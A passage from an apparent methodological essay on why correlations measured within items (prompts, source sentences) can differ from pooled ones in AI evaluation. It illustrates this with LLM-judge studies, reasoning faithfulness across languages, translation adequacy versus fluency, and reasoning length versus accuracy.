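The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But ranking the judges by pooled correlation gives the same order as ranking them by captured gain, whereas ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who picked a judge from this list by its pooled correlation would have picked the best one, but would have expected too much of it. Five judges are too few to show that this holds in general, and the captured gain is in any case the most direct measure of what the developer wants.

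Even at the right level, the result depends on which outputs the evaluator includes. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the captured gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. A test of a judge should therefore use answers as similar to each other as the ones the judge will have to choose among.

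### Judges agree more about models than about single texts

A judge that is unreliable on single answers can still be good at ranking models. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) score texts that 32 models wrote for 100 writing tasks, at 11 settings of generation randomness. When the models were ranked by average score, the mean correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.99. On single texts by one model, the mean correlation was 0.72. A stricter measure of agreement, which is also lower when one judge consistently gives higher scores than another, averaged 0.67.

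The single-text figure measures agreement between judges across one model's responses to different tasks, so it is not a within-item correlation. It includes any agreement about which tasks produced better writing. If these judges resemble Landesberg's, they would probably agree less when comparing several responses to the same task.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to noise and to the judges' reliance on surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. Noise alone could explain much of it. Averaging over 100 texts makes independent errors ten times smaller, and the models were easy to tell apart, with mean scores from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10. Eight of them had no training in following instructions. A ranking correlation of 0.99 over such a wide range is weak evidence that the judges could order a few leading models. The judges also agreed less about texts by the best model,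 DeepSeek-R1 (average correlation between judges 0.62), than about texts by the eight models without instruction training (0.81).

Song and colleagues advise evaluators to "validate at the granularity you deploy". For a leaderboard, that means checking whether judges agree on models. A training method that rewards a model answer by answer requires a check that judges agree on individual answers, and their agreement on models is weak evidence of that.

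### When the cause belongs to the whole group

Some causes act on a whole group at once and can be seen only by comparing groups, so the lowest level is not always the right one.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their answers do not always depend on it. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence, which they call faithfulness, in four small open models and eight languages. In one test, they replaced a word of the written reasoning with its opposite and recorded how much less likely the model became to give its original answer. A large drop meant the answer had depended on the reasoning.

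On questions that mainly require factual knowledge, the correlation between a language's average confidence and its average faithfulness was −0.97. In languages where the models were less sure of their answers, such as Yoruba, the answers depended more on the reasoning. But among answers in the same language, the correlation between confidence and faithfulness averaged −0.01.

Both figures are useful. Someone who wants to know whether a model's doubt about a particular answer makes it rely more on its reasoning should hold the language fixed, because language affects both confidence and faithfulness. On this evidence, doubt does not have that effect. A safety team deciding which languages are most worth monitoring for written reasoning should compare the languages, because holding the language fixed would remove the differences the team wants to know about.

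Resck and colleagues argue that the cause is a lack of knowledge in languages with little training text. A model that can't recall an answer has to work it out. They point out that a cause at the level of the language should produce this pattern, a strong relation between languages and none within them. It lowers a language's average confidence and raises its average faithfulness without linking the two across individual answers. In the covariance formula, it adds only to the between-group part, much as a system's fixed style affected only the differences between systems.

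The pattern fits this explanation but does not establish it. There are only eight languages, and Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the spread in the amount of training text. The languages also differ in other ways, such as script and grammar. The models gave valid answers to 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the missing answers might have followed a different pattern. The −0.97 also comes from the setting in which confidence explained the most. Over all 216 combinations of measures, tests and question types, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

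The near-zero figure within languages also doesn't quite fit the explanation. The one-word change affected 4% of knowledge answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. If these were answers a model could not recall, one might expect it to be less confident in them than in its other answers in the same language. The confidence measure may have been too coarse to show this difference. The median probability that models gave their own answers was 1.00, so confidence had little room to vary. A better measure of what a model knows might reveal a relation within languages.

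### The disputed level in translation

Lim and colleagues call the single source sentence the appropriate level for understanding how people and machines should choose among translations. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, define naturalness, their counterpart to fluency, only for a system's output as a whole, not for single sentences. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably distinguish its translations from texts originally written in the target language.

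Some faults appear only across many sentences, even though readers can easily tell when a single sentence sounds wrong. Suppose a system translates every informal greeting as "Hello". Each translation is good English, so an expert looking at one sentence would have nothing to correct. But English speakers also write "Hi" and "Hey", so anyone who read ten thousand of the translations would notice that something was wrong. Comparing translations of one sentence can't detect this pattern.

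Changing the level can also change what a score measures. Yuan and colleagues show that binary F1 becomes almost identical to accuracy when an evaluator computes it for each item and averages the results.

The argument for measuring at the sentence level is that translators choose their words one sentence at a time, whereas system averages also reflect general ability, which can hide the trade-off.

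In practice, the two approaches are closer than their definitions suggest. Flamich and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a choice between two translations of one German sentence, "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

Their main experiment also works sentence by sentence. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write 1,024 translations of every sentence in a test set. They scored each translation's naturalness by how predictable its words were to another language model, and averaged these scores. For each of several relative weightings of accuracy and naturalness, they picked the best translation of every sentence and averaged the results. This produced a curve of the best combinations available to a system, so the trade-off for the whole system is the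 average of the trade-offs within sentences. The same method works on the nine invented translations. Any weighting that favours adequacy selects the third translation of every sentence, which gives averages of (7, 5), and any weighting that favours fluency selects the first, which gives (5, 7).

That equivalence holds only when both qualities are plain averages of sentence scores. Naturalness as Flamich and colleagues formally define it isn't necessarily an average, and the "Hello" habit shows how it can differ from one. They describe the study by Lim and colleagues as similar to theirs and don't present their own work as a rebuttal. They call their approach more general, since they prove that a trade-off exists for practically any measure of accuracy. The two groups disagree about what fluency is, but a translator revising one sentence can follow Lim and colleagues without settling that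 question.

A buyer comparing finished systems needs to know whether one is better on both qualities. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on five sets of translations that experts had marked for errors. In 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the set, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so a buyer would have to decide which quality mattered more. In the remaining pairs, one system was better on both, so a buyer could choose it without giving up either quality, even if there was a trade-off between them in every sentence it translated.

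## Collecting scores and estimating the relation within items

Measuring a within-item correlation requires several outputs for each item, but many test sets keep only one answer per system. The outputs can come from several systems, or from one system sampled repeatedly with some randomness. A developer studying one system should sample that system repeatedly, so that differences in ability between systems don't hide part of the trade-off.

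### From outputs to a correlation

The first step is to remove duplicate outputs. A model that translates "Thank you" ten times may produce only two different translations. Two points always lie on a straight line, so unless they tie on one of the scores, their correlation is +1 or −1, however the two qualities are related. With the duplicates left in, that correlation would seem to rest on ten data points instead of two. Duplicates belong in the data only if the goal is to measure how a system behaves on average, not which outputs are possible.

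The next step is to score the two qualities separately, with different raters or separate requests to a judge, so that a high mark for one doesn't influence the other. Higher should mean better on both scales, because the sign of a correlation is easy to misread otherwise. In *Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bakdash and Marusich (2017) reanalysed an experiment in which 11 people each completed four blocks of visual searches. The correlation between reaction time and accuracy was +0.38 across all 44 blocks but −0.41 within people. Bakdash and Marusich interpret the −0.41 as a trade-off in which people lose accuracy by going faster. But a shorter reaction time is faster, so the negative correlation means that people were more accurate in their faster blocks, which is the opposite of a trade-off. The sign still reverses between the pooled and within-person correlations.

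The evaluator then subtracts each item's mean from its scores, which leaves only the within-item steps from the covariance split. This removes anything that shifts all of an item's scores by the same amount, including difficulty. In the translation table, every sentence then has the same three pairs of scores, (−1, +1), (0, 0) and (+1, −1), and the correlation over all nine pairs is −1.

Ordinary software will overstate the precision of this correlation because it does not account for the item means already estimated from the data. With 100 items and two outputs each, it will use 198 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information). Bakdash and Marusich's formula, *N*(*k* − 1) − 1 for *N* items with *k* outputs each, gives only 99. If the correlation is near zero, the software's 95% confidence interval will be about ±0.14 when it should be ±0.20.

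Shuffling the scores shows what correlations chance alone would produce. The evaluator keeps the adequacy scores fixed, randomly reassigns each item's fluency scores among that item's outputs, and recalculates the within-item correlation, usually a few thousand times. Each item keeps the same set of scores, so its mean and the between-item correlation do not change. For the nine translations, each sentence's fluency scores can go in six orders, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. Only one gives a correlation of −1, so the probability of getting that result by chance is about 0.5%.

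This calculation treats the three sentences as separate pieces of evidence. They are not separate if a different system wrote each column of the table, because the habits of the same three systems then appear in every row. In that case, the evaluator should keep each system's fluency scores together and move them as a set. There are only six ways to do that, so the probability of −1 by chance is one in six.

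The last step is to compute a confidence interval. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeping all of an item's outputs together, until the new sample has as many items as the original. Repeating this many times and calculating the correlation each time gives a range of correlations, and the middle 95% form the interval. The software package by Bakdash and Marusich offers a different method, which redraws observations within each person. In AI evaluation, that would keep the same items in every sample and so ignore the chance that other items would have behaved differently. Suppose a test has 20 items, half with a true correlation of +0.5 and half with −0.5, and a very large number of outputs for each. Redrawing outputs would give an average correlation of zero with almost no uncertainty. Redrawing items would give an interval of about ±0.22, which better reflects the uncertainty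 from having only 20 items.

### How noisy a single item is

The correlation for a single item is almost useless when it is computed from only a handful of outputs. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation across four outputs is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1.

| Outputs for the item | Chance of a correlation of −0.5 or lower | Range containing 95% of results |
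|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | −1.00 to +1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.95 to +0.95 |
| 6 | 16% | −0.81 to +0.81 |
| 10 | 7% | −0.63 to +0.63 |
| 16 | 2% | −0.50 to +0.50 |

An evaluator with 200 items and four outputs per item should expect about 50 of the items to show a correlation of −0.5 or lower even if the two qualities are unrelated.

The average correlation across many items can be precise even when each item's correlation is noisy. With 300 items and four outputs each, chance would move the average by only about ±0.07. Dividing the same 1,200 outputs among 120 items with ten each would reduce that to ±0.06, and 600 items with two each would raise it to ±0.08. Because the split has little effect on the average's precision, the better reason to prefer more items is that a small set may be unrepresentative. More outputs per item are useful when someone needs to know about particular items.

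### Three estimators

There are three common ways to combine the items, and they can give noticeably different answers.

The simplest method is to calculate a correlation for each item and average them. Every item counts equally, so this is the closest of the three methods to what happens on a typical item, but it gives full weight to items where almost nothing varies. DiIanni and Deutsch point out that if all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with an insignificant error, the calculation turns that error into an extreme outlier. Suppose nine of ten translations are perfect and the tenth has one trivial flaw in adequacy and another in fluency. The correlation for that sentence is +1, and the sentence counts as much as one whose translations range from excellent to useless. If the two flaws are in different translations, the correlation is −0.11. With few outputs per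 item, the average also tends to be a little closer to zero than the true correlation.

The second estimator is the one in the procedure above, a single correlation of all the item-centred scores. It makes good use of items with few outputs. Bakdash and Marusich apply it to a study that measured the volume of part of the brain in 72 people, twice each, about five years apart. Two observations per person would make every individual correlation +1 or −1, but the centred correlation between age and volume was −0.70, with an interval from −0.81 to −0.56. (Comparing different people at a single time gave only about −0.4.)

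Items with widely varying outputs dominate the centred correlation, and a single bad score can too. DiIanni and Deutsch added random noise or one extreme outlier to a set of expert translation scores and measured how far each estimator fell. Noise lowered the centred correlation less than it lowered the average of per-sentence correlations, but the outlier lowered it more. They consider the outlier problem less serious because an evaluator can usually find extreme scores by inspecting the data and limit them.

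The choice of estimator can change how scorers rank. When DiIanni and Deutsch compared automatic translation scorers with experts, metametrics_qe ranked 19th by average per-sentence correlation (0.221) but 8th by centred correlation (0.321). PrismRefMedium had a higher average per-sentence correlation (0.307) than centred correlation (0.222). Both estimators hold the sentence fixed, so differences in sentence difficulty cannot explain these gaps.

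A mixed-effects model is the third option. It is a regression that estimates some quantities for all the data and lets others vary from item to item. For translation, it could be:

*fluency = baseline + item's offset + within-item slope × (adequacy − item's mean adequacy) + between-item slope × item's mean adequacy + error*

For the nine translations, the within-item slope is −1 and the between-item slope is +1. A slope is easier to use than a correlation because it gives the change in fluency, in points, that goes with one more point of adequacy. The model can also handle unequal numbers of outputs per item, and a logistic version can handle right-or-wrong answers.

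The model needs the separate slopes because giving each item its own offset does not by itself hold the item fixed. If the raw adequacy scores enter the model with a single slope, as is common, that slope mixes the within-item and between-item relations. The fewer outputs each item has, the more the between-item relation affects the slope.

If the within-item slope may differ between items, the model can also estimate that variation by pulling each item's slope towards the average. Bakdash and Marusich warn that such models generally need more data and are harder to specify and interpret. For most purposes, the centred correlation is a reasonable main result, reported alongside the average of the per-item correlations. If their signs differ, the relation probably depends on how much an item's outputs vary, and one number will not describe it.

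### When all of an item's scores are equal

The correlation within an item is undefined if all its outputs get the same score on either quality, because the calculation divides by a standard deviation of zero. This happens often. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined translations from 13 to 15 systems. Experts had scored the translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error with a category and a severity. Among pairs of translations of the same sentence, 53% had equal scores in English–German, 42% in Chinese–English and 44% in English–Russian. Most of the tied English–German pairs had no errors. Ties should become more common as systems improve.

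Software usually drops items whose correlation is undefined from the average without warning. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate results. They rounded the scores of Metric-X, one of the two best automatic scorers in a 2022 competition, into a small number of equal-width bands. Translations of similar quality then got the same score, so the sentences that were hardest to rank dropped out of the average. The average correlation with the experts rose by a large margin, even though rounding had only removed information from the scores.

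Counting undefined items as zero avoids the inflation but pulls the average towards zero. If 40 of 100 items are undefined and the other 60 average −0.3, the result is −0.3 with the undefined items left out and −0.18 with them counted as zero. Neither figure is wrong, but readers need to know which one is reported. In the centred correlation, an item with no variation on either score adds nothing. An item with variation on only one score adds to that score's variance but not to the covariance, which pulls the result slightly towards zero.

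Deutsch and colleagues prefer to count pairs of translations. Their measure is the share of pairs that a scorer orders as the experts do or correctly scores as tied, so it is always defined. A study of trade-offs can count pairs too. For each pair of outputs to the same item, one output is better on both qualities, each is better on one (a trade-off), or they tie on at least one. All three pairs in the easy row of the translation table are trade-offs. Adding the translation that scored (10, 10) makes six pairs. Three are still trade-offs, one has a translation that is better on both qualities, and two are ties on one quality.

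If every output for an item ties at full marks on both qualities, the scores can't reveal a trade-off on that item. An evaluator should report how many such items there are.

### Three groupings and the sentinel test

Deutsch and colleagues define the three groupings that translation researchers use when they compare automatic scores with those of experts.

| Grouping | Calculation | Result for the nine translations |
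|---|---|---|
| No grouping | One correlation over every output | +0.8 |
| By item | A correlation across systems for each item, then the average | −1 |
| By system | A correlation across items for each system, then the average | +1 |

The third result assumes that one system wrote each column. Only grouping by item removes the effect of item difficulty; grouping by system does not. WMT, a machine translation conference, runs an annual competition for translation scorers. The competition traditionally grouped scores by item, but it used no grouping in 2021 and reported results for grouping by item, grouping by system and no grouping in 2022.

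Papers use different names for the same way of grouping scores. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "input level" for grouping by item and "item level" for grouping by system. A correlation reported as "item-level" could therefore use either grouping, so it is worth checking the formula.

Gao and colleagues also provide the best argument for not grouping by item. They ran 32 automatic scorers on 30 data sets covering summaries, stories, dialogue, translation and text written from data. To test stability, they repeatedly split the items in half and checked whether the scorers ranked in the same order on both halves. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the pooled scores gave the most stable rankings and was the best at telling two scorers apart. But a stable measure can consistently measure the wrong thing. Scorers probably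 differ in how well they detect hard items, and pooling would include that difference in the ranking even if the evaluation wasn't meant to measure it.

A sentinel, an automatic scorer that lacks information it would need to score properly, exposes this problem. Perrella and colleagues introduced sentinels in 2024, and DiIanni and Deutsch included one in their comparison that sees only the source sentence. Any credit it gets must come from guessing difficulty, which it can do by learning that long or technical sentences tend to get lower marks.

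With pooling, this sentinel ranked 13th of 26 scorers, ahead of CometKiwi, which does read the translation. A second sentinel, which saw only a human reference translation, had a pooled correlation of 0.246 with the experts and, like the first, a correlation of zero within sentences. Both sentinels scored 0.429 on the pair-counting measure because they predict a tie every time and about 43% of the pairs were ties. BLEU scored 0.431 on that measure, barely better than always predicting a tie.

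A third sentinel is given the translation but not the source, so it can score how well a text reads but not whether it is faithful. Its average per-sentence correlation with the experts was 0.298, 11th of the 26. Grouping by item does not expose this sentinel, because translations of the same sentence differ in fluency. Automatic adequacy scores therefore call for caution, since a scorer can agree fairly well with experts about which translation is better without access to the source.

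An evaluator can test a suspected trade-off by replacing each output's fluency score with the average for its item, as in the earlier example of a judge's scores. For the nine translations, this raises the pooled correlation from 0.8 to 0.95.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* describes a measure that amounts to a fourth grouping, by pairs of systems. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two systems' scores on every item and correlates the differences in one score with the differences in the other. The measure is meant to estimate how much human scoring an automatic scorer can save, and it squares the correlations, which removes their sign. Without the squaring, this grouping would suit studies of trade-offs. Subtracting one system's score from the other's on the same item removes the item's difficulty, and the gap in general ability between the two systems doesn't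 affect the correlation because it is the same on every item. In the earlier model with ability and difficulty terms, grouping by pairs of systems would give a correlation of −1 instead of −0.6, and it would need only one output per system for each item.

### Reasoning length and correctness

Developers pay for every word of a model's written reasoning, so it is useful to know whether longer reasoning makes answers more accurate. Comparing different questions cannot show this, because hard questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

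Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, had two small models answer each question ten times in two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Across questions, the correlation between answer length and accuracy ranged from −0.16 to −0.72, depending on the model and the problem set. On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and right answers fewer than 3,000. Answers were shortest on average for questions that a model always got right and longest for those it always got wrong, as one would expect if difficulty both lengthened answers and made them less accurate.

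Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared reasoning chains for the same question. They drew 16 chains per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. They subtracted each question's mean length and mean correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from each chain's values, dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and correlated the remaining differences in length and correctness.

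For most models, on both sets of questions, shorter chains still went with correct answers. Feng and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which agreed in sign wherever the correlation was statistically significant. The relation was clearest on the harder mathematics questions. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer chains. Difficulty could have produced a false correlation across questions. For most models it did not, but nobody could have known that without the analysis that accounted for difficulty.

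One correlation is still a poor summary, because the relation is curved. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length, accuracy rose and then fell with length in three of the four combinations of model and problem set. It peaked at the second-shortest answer in two of those and at the fourth-shortest in the other. In the fourth combination, the shortest answers were the most accurate.

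*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in three Qwen3 models. It measured each answer's length as its distance, in standard deviations, from the mean length of the correct answers to the same question. On questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that mean and fell on both sides. On easier and harder questions, accuracy barely changed with length.

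The method partly produces the flat lines, since accuracy has little room to vary on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. It may also partly produce the peak. If a question has only a few correct answers, their mean length will be close to their own lengths, while wrong answers can be any length, so accuracy would look highest near the mean even if length did not matter. Su and colleagues also found a rise and fall in accuracy using ranks, which do not have this problem, so the curve is more believable.

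A curve like this means that brevity trades off against correctness only among the shortest answers. Beyond the peak, a shorter answer is more likely to be right. He and colleagues use this in training. For each question, they split a batch of answers into a shorter and a longer half, then reward shorter answers if the shorter half is more accurate and longer answers if the longer half is. Models trained this way used up to 37% fewer tokens than the original models and were up to four percentage points more accurate than models given standard training.

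That still doesn't mean that length itself causes errors. Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but not for what happens during a particular attempt. A model that goes down a dead end will write more and may also be more likely to get the answer wrong. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors more consistently than length did, and that deleting those branches from failed attempts substantially improved accuracy. Su and colleagues also cut off every answer at about 8,000 tokens, so some of the long wrong answers were probably unfinished.

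### What to report

Readers need both the within-item and between-item correlations, because either can mislead without the other. Gao and colleagues dismiss the correlation between item averages as having no significance in evaluation, since it may reflect item difficulty. That is fair when testing an automatic scorer, but in a study of trade-offs, the same correlation shows how strongly difficulty could be hiding the relation within items.

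An evaluation should also report the share of each score's variance that lies between items, so that readers can work out the pooled correlation. Readers need the number of outputs per item to interpret this share. With four outputs per item, about 25% of the variance will lie between items even if the scores are unrelated to the item, because averages of four vary by chance. With 16 outputs, the figure is about 6%. The same chance variation mixes some of the within-item relation into the between-item correlation.

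A report on the nine translations would be sufficient if it gave the within-item correlation (−1), the between-item correlation (+1), the share of variance in both scores that lies between items (90%), and the number of items and distinct outputs per item (three of each, with none dropped). A report on a real study should also give the confidence interval, the estimator, and the source of the outputs.

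A plot should show one line per item. Resck and colleagues do this for languages in their study of written reasoning. They mark each language's average, draw one long line through the averages, and add a short line for the slope within each language. The long line falls steeply, while the short ones are flat on average, so the difference between the two levels is easy to see. Bakdash and Marusich recommend plots that give every person a line with the same slope. These show the common relation clearly but hide anyone who differs from it. Fitting each item's line separately avoids that, although with four outputs per item the slopes will vary widely by chance. If there are hundreds of items, a random sample of about 30 will keep the plot readable.

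## A measured case from machine translation

Translation theorists have long expected adequacy and fluency to conflict, but people who run translation evaluations have found that the two scores rise together. Lim and colleagues argue that both are right, because the theorists have a single sentence in mind and the evaluations cover many. Their evidence is strong when a translation model supplies the scores and much weaker when people do.

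### An old conflict and a high correlation

*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* traces the expected conflict to Friedrich Schleiermacher, who wrote in 1813 that a translator must move either the reader towards the writer or the writer towards the reader. For example, a word-for-word translation of an idiom may keep its meaning but sound foreign, while a natural paraphrase may lose some of the meaning.

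The opposing view usually rests on *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), a report on that year's WMT competition. More than 100 people judged the translations. One method used two five-point scales, one for how much of the meaning a translation expressed and one for how good its language was. The two scores were so highly correlated that Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested the distinction between them "might be false".

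But the correlations behind that remark compare systems, not individual translations. For each of 12 combinations of language pair and test set, Callison-Burch and colleagues ranked five to eight systems by average adequacy and again by average fluency. The two rankings had correlations from 0.71 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.89. Systems that kept more of the meaning therefore also tended to produce more fluent translations, but raters may still have been able to tell the two qualities apart in a single translation. In the earlier model with ability and difficulty terms, system averages correlated at +0.92 even though every output involved a trade-off.

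Lim and colleagues treat the evaluators' finding as one about pooled scores, so they don't test the 2007 result directly. Someone else could, because the workshop page from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2007) has the individual judgments available for download, including the sentence, the system and both scores.

The within-sentence correlation in those data might be positive. Machine translations were much worse in 2007, and Denkowski (2010) notes that raters struggle to get any meaning from a very disfluent translation. Flamich and colleagues likewise expect the two qualities to rise together in poor translations and to trade off only near the frontier.

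The 2007 raters were also unreliable. Two people judging the same translation gave it the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended asking people to rank translations instead. WMT used rankings from 2008 to 2016, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). In 2017 it switched to a single score that focused on adequacy, partly because another study had found that fluency and adequacy were highly correlated.

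### Eight ways to refund a book

Lim and colleagues illustrate the conflict with German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", all from WMT competitions. Each translation starts with 25 points for each quality and loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

| Translation | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
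| Ich habe dir eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe dir das Buch zurückerstattet. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen das Buch erstattet. | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet. | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung für das Buch erteilt. | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

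The paper singles out the first, sixth and last of these. The first uses "gab" ("gave"), which is less exact than a form of "ausstellen" ("issue"). The last uses the right verb, but in a past tense that German speakers typically keep for formal writing. The sixth falls between them on both qualities. Across all eight translations, the correlation between the two qualities is about −0.76.

Even so, a translator would have no reason to choose the first or the last. "Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet" is as fluent as the first and more adequate, and the version with "erteilt" is as adequate as the last and more fluent. The frontier among these eight translations runs only from (24.2, 25) to (25, 24), so moving from the first point to the second adds just one minor fluency error. The fractional scores also reflect some noise in the ratings. When several systems submitted the same translation,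 raters sometimes scored the copies differently, and Lim and colleagues averaged the results.

### Three collections and two kinds of score

The study uses three collections of translations. Lim and colleagues removed duplicates and dropped any source sentence with fewer than four distinct translations, which left these totals:

| Collection | Who translated | Source sentences | Distinct translations per sentence |
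|---|---|---|---|
| Process studies (CRITT) | People in 15 studies of how translators work | 399 | 10.9 |
| Learner translations (RLTC) | People learning to translate into Russian | 1,079 | 10.5 |
| WMT translations (MTMQM) | Systems in the 2020–2023 competitions | 11,219 | 9.9 |

The first kind of score comes from NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. If *x* is the source sentence and *y* its translation, the adequacy score is log *p*(*x*|*y*), the log probability that the model assigns to the source when it translates *y* back. A translation that leaves something out makes the source harder to recover, so it should score lower. The fluency score is log *p*(*y*), the log probability that the model assigns to the translation when given no source. Both scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

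The second kind comes from errors that people marked in the learner and WMT translations. For the WMT collection, Lim and colleagues deducted points from the adequacy score for accuracy and terminology errors, and from the fluency score for errors of fluency, style and local convention (such as date formats). Most minor punctuation errors lowered the score by only 0.1 points. A translation too garbled for raters to pick out separate errors got zero for both qualities.

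For each source sentence, Lim and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores across its translations. They then shuffled the scores within each sentence and used a *t*-test to compare the real correlations with the shuffled ones. The *t* value is the average difference (real minus shuffled) divided by its standard error, so a large negative value means that the real correlations were reliably lower than chance would produce.

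| Collection | Source of scores | Pooled correlation | *t* | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process studies | Model | +0.625 | −7.8 | −0.39 |
| Learner | Model | +0.685 | −10.5 | −0.32 |
| WMT | Model | +0.675 | −62.1 | −0.59 |
| Learner | People | −0.085 | −7.2 | −0.22 |
| WMT | People | +0.392 | −3.3 | −0.03 |

The last column is *t* divided by the square root of the number of source sentences. Unlike *t*, it doesn't grow just because a collection is larger. The calculation includes every source sentence, but some in the human-scored data probably dropped out of the test because all their translations tied on one quality. That would make the last two figures somewhat too small.

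### The model's scores and the length of a sentence

With the model's scores, most source sentences in all three collections had a negative correlation, while the pooled correlations were strongly positive. Lim and colleagues found the same reversal with a second translation model, M2M100, so it isn't specific to NLLB-200. M2M100's pooled correlations were 0.689, 0.703 and 0.801, and the *t* values were −5.5, −10.3 and −67.0.

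Some of the reversal depends on length, because longer texts get lower scores on both measures regardless of quality. In the paper's examples, log *p*(*y*) runs from −43 to −70 for the eight refund translations, from −498 to −848 for 12 translations of a passage about a development organisation in Ghana, and from −1,904 to −2,688 for seven translations of a longer passage about distant galaxies. The adequacy scores fall in the same order. The pooled correlation across the 27 translations is 0.74, but length alone would make it strongly positive. With human scores for the same translations, the pooled correlation is only 0.14, which is not statistically significant.

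Length can also produce a negative correlation within an item. Three of the 12 translations of the Ghana passage leave out its last sentence. They correctly get the three lowest adequacy scores, but they also get the three highest fluency scores. Their fluency scores are high because the model has fewer words to predict, not because the rest of the passage reads better. The correlation within this passage is below −0.9, and much of it comes from these omissions.

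Dividing each log probability by the number of words would remove most of this effect. *EPIC-EuroParl-UdS* (2026) uses averages of this kind to measure how improbable the words in professional translations from the European Parliament are under a language model and under a translation model. The expected negative relation appeared only in simpler segments, below 11 bits per word. (A word carries 11 bits if the model gave it a probability of about one in 2,000.) But the study compares different segments instead of several translations of the same one, so differences in difficulty could be hiding a trade-off in the harder segments.

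In the study of literary translation, controlling for length moved the correlation between fluency and adequacy from −0.037 to −0.083 across 130,486 paragraphs. With length controlled, the correlation was −0.078 for human translators, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma, a recent language model. These correlations are tiny, and they too are calculated across different paragraphs. But they suggest that the strong negative correlations from NLLB-200 are a poor guide to the size of any trade-off.

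### What the human scores add

Human scores are the better test of whether adequacy and fluency compete, because they don't automatically fall with every extra word. A longer sentence does still have more room for errors.

Most within-sentence correlations in the WMT collection were again negative, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off because 58.4% of adequacy scores and 55.6% of fluency scores were at the maximum. In the earlier example of ten translations with one adequacy flaw and one fluency flaw among them, the correlation was +1 if both flaws were in the same translation and −0.11 otherwise. If such flaws fall at random, 90% of the correlations are negative even though their average is zero.

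The shuffling test avoids this problem because the shuffled scores contain the same ties. Its result for the WMT collection, *t* = −3.3, is statistically significant, but the effect is very small. With ten translations per sentence, the difference between a real and a shuffled correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.47 from chance alone, so an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations corresponds to an average within-sentence correlation of roughly −0.02. Even if ties had eliminated two thirds of the sentences, the average correlation would be only about −0.03.

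The statistical significance is also less certain than it looks. The same systems translated hundreds of sentences in each competition, so the sentences are not independent evidence.

The way raters marked errors may have lowered the correlation between the two scores. Freitag and colleagues instructed raters of the 2020 data to mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe. If one stretch of text contained several errors, raters were to record only the worst, and in a tie to choose accuracy over fluency. A translation with many serious adequacy errors could therefore have fluency errors that nobody recorded. Because the average correlation is so close to zero, even a slight bias of this kind could change its sign.

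On the other hand, differences in ability between systems probably hide part of the trade-off, since the systems with fewer accuracy errors in the 2020 data mostly had fewer fluency errors too.

The positive pooled correlation of 0.392 is much larger than the within-sentence effect. Document difficulty is a likely cause, since Freitag and colleagues found that all the machine translation systems did poorly on the same documents. Raters may also contribute, because each rater scored every system's translation of the documents assigned to them, so a strict rater could lower both scores for a whole set of translations.

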